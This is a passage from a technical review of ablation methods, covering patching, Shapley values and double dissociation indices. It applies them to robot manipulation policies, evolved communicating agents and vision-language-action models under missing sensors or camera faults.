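The way a channel is removed can differ even within one experiment. In *CoTacWAM*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm with a camera on its head, another near its wrist, and a touch pad on each of its two fingertips. They compared their own model, CoTacWAM, with three others that also use touch, and removed touch in whatever way each model's design allowed. The tasks included wiping a whiteboard and picking up a piece of tofu and putting it in a bowl. The table gives success rates in per cent, with and without touch, from 20 trials per condition.

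| Model | How the team removed touch | Wiping | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | Left out the touch inputs and ran only the vision and action parts of the network | 45 → 30 | 45 → 35 |
| N₀-VTLA | Left out the force readings and marked them as unavailable | 15 → 10 | 65 → 30 |
| N₀-TWAM | Replaced the images from the touch pads with zeros | 55 → 30 | 30 → 25 |
| CoTacWAM | Removed both pads and marked them as unavailable | 80 → 60 | 85 → 55 |

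N₀-TWAM requires a fixed set of image streams, so the team set the touch images to zero instead of removing them. The network's encoders, which turn images into features, still processed the zeroed images, and Jin and colleagues note that the resulting features can be non-zero. The rest of the network may therefore still have received a touch signal describing a blank image.

CoTacWAM avoids this with a mask. A small network combines the features from touch and wrist vision with three flags, one for each pad and one for the wrist camera:

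*h* = MLP([*z*(touch); *z*(wrist); *m*])

Here, *z* stands for the features from each sense, *m* for the three flags, and *h* for the combined description that the policy uses. The flags let the network distinguish a missing pad from a working pad that isn't touching anything. The network learned this distinction by training on incomplete inputs. In 20 per cent of training samples it received touch without wrist vision, and in another 20 per cent it received wrist vision without touch. Training also withheld one of the two pads with 10 per cent probability.

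Ablating touch also required removing it from the models' memory. N₀-VTLA compares its current force readings with readings from the start of the episode, and N₀-TWAM keeps earlier frames. If the earlier readings and frames had remained, the models would still have had real touch information.

These differences make it hard to compare how much the four models depend on touch. N₀-TWAM lost 25 percentage points on wiping and CoTacWAM lost 20, but N₀-TWAM received blank images while CoTacWAM received a "missing" signal it had seen in training. Each trial accounts for 5 points, so N₀-VTLA's 5-point loss on wiping is a single trial. The models differed much more clearly without wrist vision. CoTacWAM succeeded in 70 per cent of wiping trials and 75 per cent of tofu trials, while the other three failed every trial on both tasks. However, CoTacWAM's training with missing inputs may explain part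 of its advantage, so the comparison does not show that the others used wrist vision more when all inputs were available.

### When a model's ablation misrepresents its source

Some researchers train networks to predict people's choices, then ablate an input to learn what the people relied on. This assumes that the network depends on the input as much as the people did. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) tested this assumption with simulated participants whose choices came from a known program.

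In one task, each simulated participant chose 200 times among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. At the setting where rewards mattered most, the program generating the choices picked at random a fixed 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picked the option with the highest learned value. Xie trained a GRU and a Transformer, and fine-tuned the language model LLaMA, to predict each choice from earlier choices and rewards. Xie then replaced each participant's rewards with another participant's and left the choices unchanged. The program received the same altered histories, so its response showed the true effect of the replacement.

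Xie measured the effect as the average loss of accuracy in predicting the choices:

effect = average of [log *p*(*a* | *h*) − log *p*(*a* | *h*′)]

Here, *p* is the probability that the model gives to the participant's actual choice *a*, *h* is the true history, and *h*′ is the history with replaced rewards. An effect of 0.69 means that the typical probability halves. The program had an effect of 2.067, with its typical probability for the actual choice falling from about 0.70 to 0.09. The effect was 0.458 for the GRU, 0.194 for LLaMA and 0.084 for the Transformer. LLaMA's typical probability fell only from 0.68 to 0.56, although it had predicted the original choices almost as well as the program.

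A likely reason is that much about past rewards can be inferred from past choices, because participants tend to stay with options that give high rewards. The network can therefore predict well without relying much on the rewards themselves. A researcher who saw only LLaMA's small response might conclude that the participants barely used the rewards, even though rewards drove most of their choices.

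Better prediction did not guarantee a more faithful response either. Xie included a simple learning model that updates the value of an option after each reward. It predicted choices worse than all three networks, but its probabilities changed more like the program's. In a second task, where participants searched a grid for rewards, LLaMA beat the simple model on both measures.

The size of the effect also depended on what replaced the rewards, even for the program. In a separate set of participants, the effect on the program was 2.060 with another participant's rewards but 1.043 with every reward set to 50. For the networks, Xie also tried deleting the rewards from the sequence. LLaMA seemed to depend on rewards more than the Transformer did when Xie swapped them (0.206 against 0.094), but less when Xie deleted them (0.152 against 0.220).

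The clearest off-distribution effect came from a setting where rewards had no influence on the choices and so could not help predict them. Deleting the rewards still produced an effect of 0.257 in the Transformer. The drop probably came from the altered format, since deletion moves every later entry to a new position.

Xie's study is a single-author preprint with one training run of LLaMA at each setting. It is also an open-loop test, meaning that the models predicted recorded choices, whereas in a closed-loop test an agent's actions determine what it observes next. But the study is a clear counterexample to the idea that an accurate model must depend on the same information as the process it imitates. Similarly, if a robot trained on human demonstrations works well without touch, this does not show that its demonstrators could have done so.

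### Patching against ablation

Patching and zero ablation can give opposite answers about the same channel. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why, using a simplified network whose decision depends on a sum of contributions from its channels. Channel *i* has activity αᵢ(*x*) on input *x*, and its weight in the decision is βᵢ. If the experimenter tests the network on input A and takes the patched value from input B, the sum changes as follows:

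change from patching = βᵢ(αᵢ(B) − αᵢ(A))

change from zero ablation = −βᵢαᵢ(A)

The effect of patching a channel depends on the difference in its level between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its level on one of them. The size of one effect therefore does not limit the size of the other.

Suppose a robot has two obstacle detectors that each output −1 when there is a box ahead and +4 when the path is clear. The robot drives on if their sum is positive. With a box ahead, the sum is −2 and it stops. Patching one detector with its value from a clear path gives −1 + 4 = 3, so the robot drives into the box. Ablating one detector by setting its output to zero gives −1, so the robot still stops. Patching shows that either detector can change the decision by itself, while ablation shows that the robot can stop with either one ablated. The results differ because the detectors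 are redundant.

In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais measured the gap between the effects of patching and ablation in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was to identify which of two named people had received an object. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais searched 364 internal parts of the model for up to six that could restore the right answer through patching. Patching them together recovered 67 to 100 per cent of the difference in the model's preference between the names. Khemais then ablated the same parts by setting them to zero. The effects of patching and ablation differed by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 means complete recovery through patching.

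This supports the claim that the two methods are not interchangeable, but the size of the gap means little. The gap was measured on five examples in one model, in a preprint by a single researcher, and the theory did not predict a particular size. The search also selected the parts by their patching effect, so they may not be typical of parts that matter under ablation.

Patching can also reveal only what differs between the two inputs. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model had to remember whether a variable held a set or a piece of text. The two programs in each pair used the same variable name, so patching between them missed the part of the circuit that copied the name. Mean ablation could detect that part, because the average came from many programs with different names. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but produced less satisfactory circuits.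 Similarly, patching the foraging robot's distance sensor between a corridor with a box and the same corridor without one would miss any role the sensor has in detecting the walls.

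## How can the jobs of two channels be told apart?

When two channels both contribute to an agent's success, removing each one separately shows how much performance drops without it, but not whether the two drops come from the same failure. To find that out, the experimenter must also remove both together. Nunley (2026) did this in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, with more than a hundred pairs of simulated agents that hear their own voice and a partner's.

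### Two voices in one input

Nunley modelled the task on the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Two agents move around a square area divided into 16 cells, each with one of two types of cover. A predator attacks every 150 time steps, and an agent survives only if it is in the right type of cover. One agent, the sentinel, receives a warning of which type will be safe. Its partner receives no warning, so it can reliably reach the right cover only by listening to the sentinel. Each trial has five attacks.

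Both agents run copies of the same network. It has two inputs for the cover beneath the agent, two for the warning and one for sound. Two outputs control movement, and a third is the agent's call, which is either on or off. The activity of the five hidden neurons follows the equation

τᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*y*ⱼ + θⱼ) + Σₖ *v*ₖᵢ *I*ₖ

Here *y*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, and τᵢ sets how slowly it changes. The function σ maps each neuron's activity, shifted by θⱼ, to a value between 0 and 1. The connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* has weight *w*ⱼᵢ, and the connection from input *I*ₖ to neuron *i* has weight *v*ₖᵢ. Because of the term −*y*ᵢ, a neuron's activity fades unless other neurons or the inputs sustain it.

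The sound input is the sum of the partner's call and the agent's own call from the previous time step. It is 0 if neither agent calls, 1 if one does and 2 if both do, so a value of 1 could come from either agent. The simulation computes the two calls before adding them, so Nunley could remove either one, whereas covering a real robot's microphone would remove both.

### Three ways to survive

Nunley evolved the networks, starting each run with a population of 30 and breeding new ones from the best for 150 generations. The fitness of a network was

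*F* = 0.9 × min(*f*) + 0.1 × mean(*f*)

where *f* is the proportion of survival in each of 20 trials. A network with complete survival in 19 trials and 80 per cent in the other scores only 0.82, because the worst trial counts for most. Nunley carried out more than 2,000 runs and analysed the 112 networks that scored a perfect 1, about 5 per cent of the total.

To find out how each network worked, Nunley held a single agent's cover and warning inputs fixed for 100 time steps and recorded its movement and calls. The inputs represented safe cover during a threat, unsafe cover during a threat, or no predator. Nunley then repeated the test without self-hearing. An agent counted as dependent on self-hearing if its total calling changed by more than 1.0, or if the difference between its movement in unsafe and safe cover fell below 1.0, meaning that it no longer responded to danger by moving differently.

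Nunley combined this result with the timing of the calls and found three main strategies. The 44 safety callers call after reaching safe cover, and the 25 alarm indicators call whenever there is a threat. Neither group depends on hearing its own calls. The 22 self-regulatory callers also call during a threat, but they depend on hearing themselves. Of the other 21 agents, five call from safety and depend on self-hearing, four call only in danger, and twelve call steadily, with no difference between conditions.

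Nunley attributes the difference to the order of events. A safety caller moves first and calls afterwards, so its escape cannot rely on the call. A self-regulatory caller starts calling when it receives the warning, and hearing its own call then helps sustain the network activity that drives its escape. Nunley suggests that self-hearing may act as an external memory for a network with only five neurons, in which case larger networks may rely on it less.

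The timing of the calls supports this explanation. Of the 47 agents that call during a threat, 47 per cent depend on self-hearing, compared with 10 per cent of the 49 that call from safety. Another profile, in which Nunley switched the cover from unsafe to safe halfway through, gives weaker support. As the explanation predicts, the most common response among agents that call from safety was to start calling at the switch, but only 15 of the 49 did so.

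### Removing each voice in the full task

Nunley then tested all 112 networks in the two-agent task, removing the agent's own voice, the partner's voice or both. With both voices present, every network scored 1.0. The table gives the average fitness of each group after each removal.

| Strategy | Agents | Without own voice | Without partner's voice | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 44 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
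| Alarm indicators | 25 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 22 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Losing the partner's voice harmed all three groups equally, but losing their own voice harmed the self-regulatory callers far more than the others. Self-regulatory callers are therefore unlikely to be simply more sensitive to any change in what they hear, because losing the partner's voice would then also have harmed them more than the others.

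However, the table cannot show a double dissociation, because it reports only one ability, survival. A more informative test would score the sentinel and its partner separately. If an agent's own voice sustains the sentinel's escape and the other agent's voice guides the one without a warning, removing the own-voice channel should mainly harm the sentinel, and removing the other channel should mainly harm its partner.

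The comparison is also partly circular. Nunley defined the self-regulatory callers partly by what happened when they could not hear themselves, so they would be expected to do badly in the full task without self-hearing. The result shows that the dependency carries over from the controlled profile to the full task, but it isn't independent evidence of the dependency. The result could still have been different, because the partner's call reaches the agent through the same input and might have replaced the agent's own.

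Nunley's averages can also be used to compare agents grouped only by when they call, which avoids the circularity. Without self-hearing, the 47 agents that call during a threat average a fitness of about 0.58. The 49 that call from safety average at least 0.80, even if the five missing from the table all scored zero. The link between calling during a threat and needing self-hearing therefore doesn't depend on how Nunley defined the groups.

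A more serious limitation is that the shares of the three strategies describe only the networks that scored a perfect 1. Most of the other runs also produced high survival, and those networks might divide the work between the two voices differently. Every run also had self-hearing available, so the experiment does not show whether agents that evolved without it would find another solution.

### What the joint removal adds

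For self-regulatory callers, removing their own voice causes a loss of 0.60, and removing the partner's voice causes a loss of 0.42. These losses add up to 1.02, but removing both voices causes a loss of only 0.77. One explanation is that the losses overlap. If surviving a particular attack requires both voices, removing either one causes a death, and adding the two losses counts that death twice. Redundant voices would instead produce small separate losses and a large joint loss.

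A floor effect could produce the same numbers. Fitness cannot fall below zero, so a loss of 1.02 was impossible. The floor is probably higher than zero, because an agent that wanders at random will sometimes be in the right cover when the predator attacks. Nunley does not report such an agent's score. If it would be about 0.23, the self-regulatory callers had already reached the floor, and the joint removal would understate the combined importance of the two voices. A floor at that level would not affect the other two groups, which scored 0.55 and 0.39 with neither voice.

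Whether the losses count as overlapping depends on the combined loss the experimenter expects from two independent channels. Geneticists have the same problem when they combine two mutations. Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025), in *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, used data on more than 20 million yeast strains to compare three rules for predicting growth with two mutations from growth with each one alone. The additive rule adds the two losses, the product rule multiplies the two relative growth rates, and the minimum rule takes the lower rate. Where the healthier single mutant grew at 72 per cent of the normal rate, the product rule had a median error of 0.8 per cent. The minimum rule's predictions were 16.8 per cent too high, and the additive rule's were 9.8 per cent too low.

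Applying these rules to Nunley's agents gives the following predictions for fitness without either voice:

| Strategy | Additive | Product | Minimum | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The product rule comes closest for all three groups and matches the self-regulatory callers exactly. It would apply if survival required two independent steps, such as keeping up the escape and finding the right cover. The first would succeed 40 per cent of the time without the agent's own voice, and the second 58 per cent of the time without the partner's. On this account, the two channels' jobs would not overlap.

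But the case for the product rule is weaker here than in yeast. Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues could check it against a huge number of gene pairs, most of which probably don't interact, whereas Nunley's agents have only one pair of voices. Multiplying group averages is also only an approximation, because the average of the individual products may differ. So we can't tell from the table whether the two voices interact.

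The joint removal shows, as the single removals could not, that the partner's voice still helps self-regulatory callers that have lost their own. These callers fall from 0.40 to 0.23 when they lose the partner's voice too. Nunley concludes that they use sound both to regulate their own escape and to guide the partner. Safety callers that have already lost the partner's voice fall by only another 0.03 when they lose their own.

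### Sharing out the credit with Shapley values

The cost of losing a channel depends on which other channels are still working. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in the 1950s, averages over all the possibilities. The experimenter imagines switching the channels on one at a time and records how much the score rises when each comes on, then averages over every possible order:

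φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ_R [*V*(*S*_R ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*_R)]

There are *n* channels and *n*! possible orders *R*. *S*_R is the set of channels that come on before channel *i* in a given order, and *V* is the agent's score when a particular set of channels is working.

For two channels, there are only two orders. In self-regulatory callers, switching on self-hearing first raises fitness from 0.23 to 0.58, a gain of 0.35. Switching it on second raises fitness from 0.40 to 1.0, a gain of 0.60. The Shapley value of self-hearing is the average of the two gains, 0.475. For hearing the partner, the gains are 0.17 and 0.42, which average 0.295. The same calculation gives these values for all three groups:

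| Strategy | Own voice | Partner's voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 0.065 | 0.385 | 0.45 |
| Alarm indicators | 0.230 | 0.380 | 0.61 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 0.475 | 0.295 | 0.77 |

The channels' Shapley values always add up to the difference between the intact score and the score with every channel switched off, so they don't count any loss twice. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list this as one of four properties and state that only the Shapley value has all four. The others are that channels with identical effects get equal values, that a channel with no effect in any combination gets zero, and that if two scores are added together, each channel's value for the combined score is the sum of its values for the separate scores. Because of the last property, calculating the values from Nunley's group averages gives the same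 answer as calculating them for each agent and then averaging.

The partner's voice has a lower Shapley value in self-regulatory callers than in safety callers, although removing only that voice lowers performance by 0.42 in both groups. The value is lower because self-regulatory callers gain little from hearing a partner when they can't hear themselves. A floor effect would also make this gain look smaller, so using Shapley values does not remove that problem.

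An average can also hide how two channels work together. The next table shows three more invented robots, each with two channels, X and Y, and an intact score of 1.0.

| Robot | Without X | Without Y | Without both | Shapley value of each channel | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.8 |

In robot D, either channel can largely replace the other. In robot E, each adds the same amount whether or not the other is working. Robot F needs both. The Shapley values are the same for all three robots, but the interactions in the last column differ. Fakhar and Hilgetag define the interaction as the joint contribution of two elements minus what each contributes when the other is missing. They call a negative interaction net redundancy and a positive one net synergy.

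The interaction is 0.77 − 0.35 − 0.17 = +0.25 for self-regulatory callers, +0.07 for safety callers and +0.08 for alarm indicators. None of the groups shows redundancy on this scale. As before, though, a floor effect could have produced the result for self-regulatory callers, and the product rule predicts it without any interaction.

### When removing two parts does less harm than removing one

In larger networks, removing one part at a time can miss important parts. Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders agent had a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections, designed by an evolutionary algorithm. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 175 when the researchers fed it noise instead of the game. Nunley's experiment lacks baselines of this kind.

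The network had one output neuron for doing nothing. Removing this neuron, with all 11 of its connections, hardly affected the score. Yet removing only its connection back to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection.

One of the twelve inputs excited the do-nothing neuron, and the neuron's inhibitory connection to itself limited this excitation. Without that connection, the neuron became overactive and the agent chose to do nothing far too often. Removing the excitatory input connection as well restored the score. Removing only the input connection did no harm, because the neuron then stayed quiet. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, and first described it in cats, where a second brain lesion reversed some of the damage from the first.

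Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from about 70,000 combinations of removals. The do-nothing neuron received the highest value, and the input that excited it received a negative one. Removing neurons one at a time had not revealed the do-nothing neuron's importance, and had suggested that two other neurons were the ones that hindered the agent.

Whether single removals give biased results, as Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude, depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The input's negative value comes from damaged networks in which nothing inhibits the do-nothing neuron. In the intact agent, that neuron is inhibited and the input connection does no measurable harm. An experimenter who wants to know what the agent would lose if one sensor failed should therefore remove that sensor alone. Shapley values are better for finding parts whose importance depends on other parts. Fakhar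 and Hilgetag recommend single removals for testing a specific hypothesis, but not for mapping a whole network. Their evidence comes from a single network, the best of 32 candidates, which scored far below the human average of 1,652.

The number of combinations limits how widely researchers can use the method. Two channels have four combinations of on and off, and twelve have 4,096. For larger systems, researchers have to test a random sample of the possible orders. Dixit and colleagues used 1,000 orders to estimate the contributions of 256 "experts", or specialised sub-networks, in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. This took just under nine days on one graphics processor. They point out that the values measure how much each part contributes but don't show how it works.

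An agent's use of its channels can also change during an episode, which a single value per channel would hide. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reports Shapley values for cameras, language instructions and joint positions at different stages of simulated robot tasks. The input with the largest contribution changed at least once between neighbouring stages in 25 of the 30 tasks.

### Measuring a double dissociation

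A Shapley value describes a contribution to one score, whereas a double dissociation involves two. Saha and colleagues combine the results of two removals on two tasks into a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(*T*₁, *T*₂) − max(*C*₁, *C*₂), 0)

The target losses, *T*₁ and *T*₂, are the drops in accuracy that each removal causes on the task it should harm. The collateral losses, *C*₁ and *C*₂, are the drops in accuracy that each removal causes on the task it should spare. The index is positive only if the smaller target loss exceeds the larger collateral loss, and it approaches 1 for a perfect double dissociation.

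Robot C, the foraging robot with a double dissociation, has target losses of 0.60 on crossing without the camera and 0.65 on search without smell. Its collateral losses are 0.04 and 0.02, so its index is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56. Robots A and B both score 0.

The index is also correct for Shallice's example, where comparing along the rows was misleading. If the intact robot scores 90 on both tasks, the smaller target loss is 0.30 (crossing without the camera) and the larger collateral loss is 0.60 (crossing without smell), so the index is 0.

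Saha and colleagues used the index on internal channels in networks of 256 units that had learned 11 short tasks, including pointing in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They compared networks whose units had a softplus response function with networks whose units had a tanh one. Removing groups of units gave an index of 0.59 in the softplus networks and 0.00 in the tanh networks. An index of 0.00 would usually suggest that the two tasks share the same mechanism.

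They then searched for groups made of weighted mixtures of units instead of whole units. A linear map *Q* converted the activity *h* of all the units into coordinates *z* = *Qh*, each of which was one such mixture. They set the coordinates for one task to zero at every time step, converted the result back and let the network continue. The index for the tanh networks rose to 0.37 when *Q* could only rotate the activity, and to 0.47 when it could also stretch and skew it. The two tasks therefore relied on partly separate activity, although no group of units belonged to just one of them.

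A flexible search like this might find a separation in any network, because the algorithm trained each map to make one set of coordinates sufficient for each task and kept the version with the largest selective losses on a preliminary test. Saha and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways, including testing pairs of tasks that share most of their computation. For those pairs, the highest index under any setting was only 0.052.

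Ten networks were also trained on another task, in which the network had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The search alone is therefore unlikely to have created the separation. These were open-loop tests, so they do not show how the removals would affect an agent in a closed loop.

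The index scores every failure as 0, which hides the difference between robot A's narrow miss of a positive value (−0.05 before the cut-off) and robot B's much larger one (−0.28). It also relies on removing one channel at a time. If two cameras can replace each other for obstacle avoidance, removing either one causes little loss and the index will be close to 0, even if neither camera is involved in finding food. The experimenter would have to remove both cameras together and treat them as one channel to find the dissociation.

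## Do robot policies use every sense they are given?

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images, a written instruction and often proprioception. Proprioception here means the robot's joint angles, hand position and gripper opening, and is also called the robot's state. In a typical design, a network pretrained on images and text turns the camera images and instruction into features. A second network, the action expert, uses these features to refine random numbers into a short sequence of movements, called a chunk. Two widely studied examples are π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T, from NVIDIA.

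Ablations show that these models use their inputs very unevenly. How much a policy relies on one input depends largely on what information the other inputs already provide.

### Removing one input at a time

*Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small policy that produces each chunk in a single refinement step, and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where objects are. The Object suite changes only the target object and keeps the layout fixed. In the Goal suite, every task starts from the same scene, so only the instruction indicates what to do. The Long suite has longer tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, from 500 episodes per suite.

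| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| Image | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
| Wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| Instruction | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| Robot state | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |

Without the instruction, the policy succeeds in 8.8 per cent of Goal episodes. A robot that carried out one of the suite's ten tasks at random would succeed about 10 per cent of the time, so the policy may still handle objects well and lack only the information about which task to do. On Object, the policy hardly needs the instruction, probably because the scene shows which task to do. Without the robot's state, the policy often fails to grasp objects and does badly on every suite.

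The results for Goal and Object come close to a double dissociation, since losing the instruction does more harm to Goal and losing the state does more harm to Object. As with robot C, no single capacity can produce this crossover. However, the full definition requires each removal to spare the other task, and losing the state also lowers performance on Goal by 52.8 percentage points. The double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues subtracts the larger collateral loss (0.528) from the smaller target loss (0.814), which gives 0.29, compared with 0.56 for robot C. The instruction has a selective role, while the policy depends on the state for nearly everything it does.

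Chen and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they removed each input from the finished policy or trained a new policy without it. Retraining is more likely, because the policy without a wrist camera still does well on three suites, whereas a sudden wrist-camera failure severely degrades the performance of much larger models on the same suites. If so, the table shows which information a policy can learn to do without, and the crossover is evidence about the tasks more than about how one policy divides work among its inputs.

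### Accurate predictions, failed episodes

The policy without state completed only 18.2 per cent of Object episodes in closed loop, although it looked normal in an open-loop test. In that test, Chen and colleagues gave it recorded observations from demonstrations and compared its commands with the demonstrator's. Its error in the position of the robot's hand was between 0.93 and 1.03 times that of the full policy. They explain that because LIBERO's scenes are fixed, a network can largely work out the arm's position from the images.

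A simple model shows how both results can be true. Let *e*ₜ be the distance between the robot's hand and the demonstrated path at step *t*:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*e*ₜ + δ

At each step, the policy adds a new error δ and corrects a fraction *k* of the error that has already built up, *e*ₜ. Suppose two policies both have a δ of 1 millimetre, but the first has a *k* of 0.2 and the second has a *k* of 0. The first policy's distance from the path levels off at δ/*k*, or 5 millimetres. The second is 100 millimetres off the path after 100 steps and misses the object. In an open-loop test, every observation comes from the demonstrated path, so *e*ₜ is always 0 and both policies score an error of 1 millimetre, whatever their *k*.

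Chen and colleagues tested whether the failures came from the policy or from situations that were already unrecoverable. They saved exact snapshots of the simulator shortly before or at the moment the robot grasped the object. Some snapshots came from successful episodes of the full policy and others from failed episodes of the policy without state. They then let each policy continue from each snapshot, with 36 continuations per combination.

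| Policy that continued | Before grasp, full policy's snapshots | Before grasp, no-state snapshots | At grasp, full policy's snapshots | At grasp, no-state snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100.0 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| No state | 38.9 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 5.6 |

The full policy rescued more than 90 per cent of the episodes that the policy without state had failed, so those situations were recoverable. The 5.6 per cent figures make the policy without state look weaker than it is, because the researchers chose those snapshots from its own failures. It finished only 38.9 to 50.0 per cent of the episodes that the full policy had brought close to success, which is fairer evidence of its weakness.

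Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the state matters less as extra information than as a clear signal that is easy to learn from, and that this helps the policy when it strays from the demonstrations. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Even so, their result limits what an offline ablation can show, because the robot may need a channel to recover from its own mistakes even if its predictions stay accurate without it.

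### When the robot's state is redundant

Larger models seem to need the state much less. Suh, Han and colleagues (*Blackout vs. Freeze*, 2026) trained versions of π0.5 and GR00T with and without it and ran them in closed loop on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. With normal cameras, π0.5 succeeded in 93.1 per cent of episodes with state and 94.4 per cent without, and GR00T in 98.7 per cent with state and 97.1 per cent without. Chen and colleagues' small policy averaged 32.0 per cent without state on the same three suites.

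The tasks alone therefore cannot explain that policy's collapse. The policy has about 109 million active parameters, while π0.5 has more than 3 billion and had already trained on many robot demonstrations. It also carried out all ten movements in a chunk before taking a new observation, whereas π0.5 took one after five movements and GR00T after eight, which gave them more chances to correct an error. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which one explains the collapse.

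In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that π0.5 benefited only slightly from the current state in simulated kitchens. They trained one version without state and five that received it in different ways, including as text in the prompt and as a direct input to the action expert. They ran 50 episodes on each of 45 short tasks. The version without state succeeded in 54.6 per cent of episodes, and the others in 55.7 to 57.7 per cent. Only the text version's gain had a 95 per cent confidence interval that excluded zero (0.2 to 6.1 percentage points).

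The effects behind these averages varied by task. Supplying the state as text added 7.0 points on picking and placing objects but only 1.6 on moving doors, drawers and similar parts. Placing the state among the image and instruction features added 6.1 points on doors and drawers but subtracted 1.2 on knobs and switches. The result of a single ablation of the state would therefore depend on the task and on where the state enters the network.

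The recent history of the state was more useful than its current value. On 20 longer tasks, the version without state succeeded in 28.4 per cent of episodes. Feeding the current state directly to the action expert gave 28.2 per cent, while feeding it the last eight states gave 39.0 per cent. To test whether the extra input positions explained the gain, Zhao and colleagues trained a control version that received the current state eight times over. It succeeded in 30.8 per cent of episodes, so most of the gain came from how the state had changed, which may indicate which part of a task the policy has finished. Lengthening the history much further, to as many as 96 states, eventually made performance worse, especially on knobs and switches.

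Most of these comparisons use one training seed per version, and all are in simulation. The "state" input also included the position of the robot's base in the kitchen, so some of its benefit may come from that location rather than from information about the robot's own body.

### Camera faults

Redundancy should become visible when another channel fails. Suh and colleagues tested this by disabling one of the two cameras in trained policies, turning its image black or freezing it on the last frame. The scene camera shows the whole workspace, and the wrist camera gives a close view of the gripper. The table gives success rates in per cent over 450 episodes, with the fault present from the start of each episode.

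| Policy | Normal | Scene black | Wrist black | Scene frozen | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with state | 93.1 | 28.9 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without state | 94.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T with state | 98.7 | 51.6 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without state | 97.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

The state input makes almost no difference when both cameras work, but it helps when one goes black. Comparing only the normal scores would not have revealed this. The state helps much less when an image freezes, and a frozen image hurts performance more than a black one in almost every case.

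Suh and colleagues traced the harm from freezing to the image becoming increasingly out of date. They measured how closely the direction of the robot's commands matched the direction in a normal episode, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With a frozen wrist camera, the typical match was 0.99 to 1.00 over the first 20 steps, while the old image was still nearly right. By steps 50 to 79, it had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07.

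Faults that both leave success rates low can also cause very different behaviour. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 with state succeeded in 21.3 per cent of episodes with a black wrist image and in none with a frozen one. The frozen image raised the share of episodes in which the robot displaced some other object from 5.3 to 42.7 per cent. In GR00T, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3 per cent of episodes with a black wrist image and 82.0 per cent with a frozen one. But when the fault began after the gripper had closed, GR00T without state dropped the object more often with a black wrist image (42.7 per cent of episodes) than with a frozen one (6.7 per cent). With state, it dropped the object in 6.7 per cent of episodes with a black image.

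Suh and colleagues tested what information the state could replace by hiding selected things from one camera without changing the physical simulation. When they hid the robot's arm and palm from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7 per cent of episodes without state and 63.3 per cent with it. When they hid the fingers from the wrist camera, GR00T succeeded in 12.7 per cent without state and 88.0 per cent with it. The state can therefore largely replace a view of the robot's own body.

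The state could not replace the wrist camera's view of the objects. With the objects hidden from that camera, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7 per cent of episodes and GR00T in none, with or without state, although the scene camera still showed the objects. The state did reduce unwanted contact, an effect the success rates do not show. With state, the share of time steps in which π0.5 touched something other than the target or the table fell from 12.6 to 9.5 per cent, and GR00T's share fell from 6.9 to 4.9 per cent.

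These differences in contact are small, and each comes from one training seed per condition. The effect also isn't general. When the wrist camera froze, π0.5 made unwanted contact in 19.5 per cent of steps with state and 12.6 per cent without it.

Suh and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With state input, π0.5 succeeded in all ten normal trials, nine of ten with a black scene image, and five of ten with a frozen scene image. It failed every trial when the wrist image was black or frozen. Without state input, it failed every trial when the scene image was black or frozen. Two of the nine successes with a black scene image involved unwanted contact, so the arm didn't always complete the task safely.

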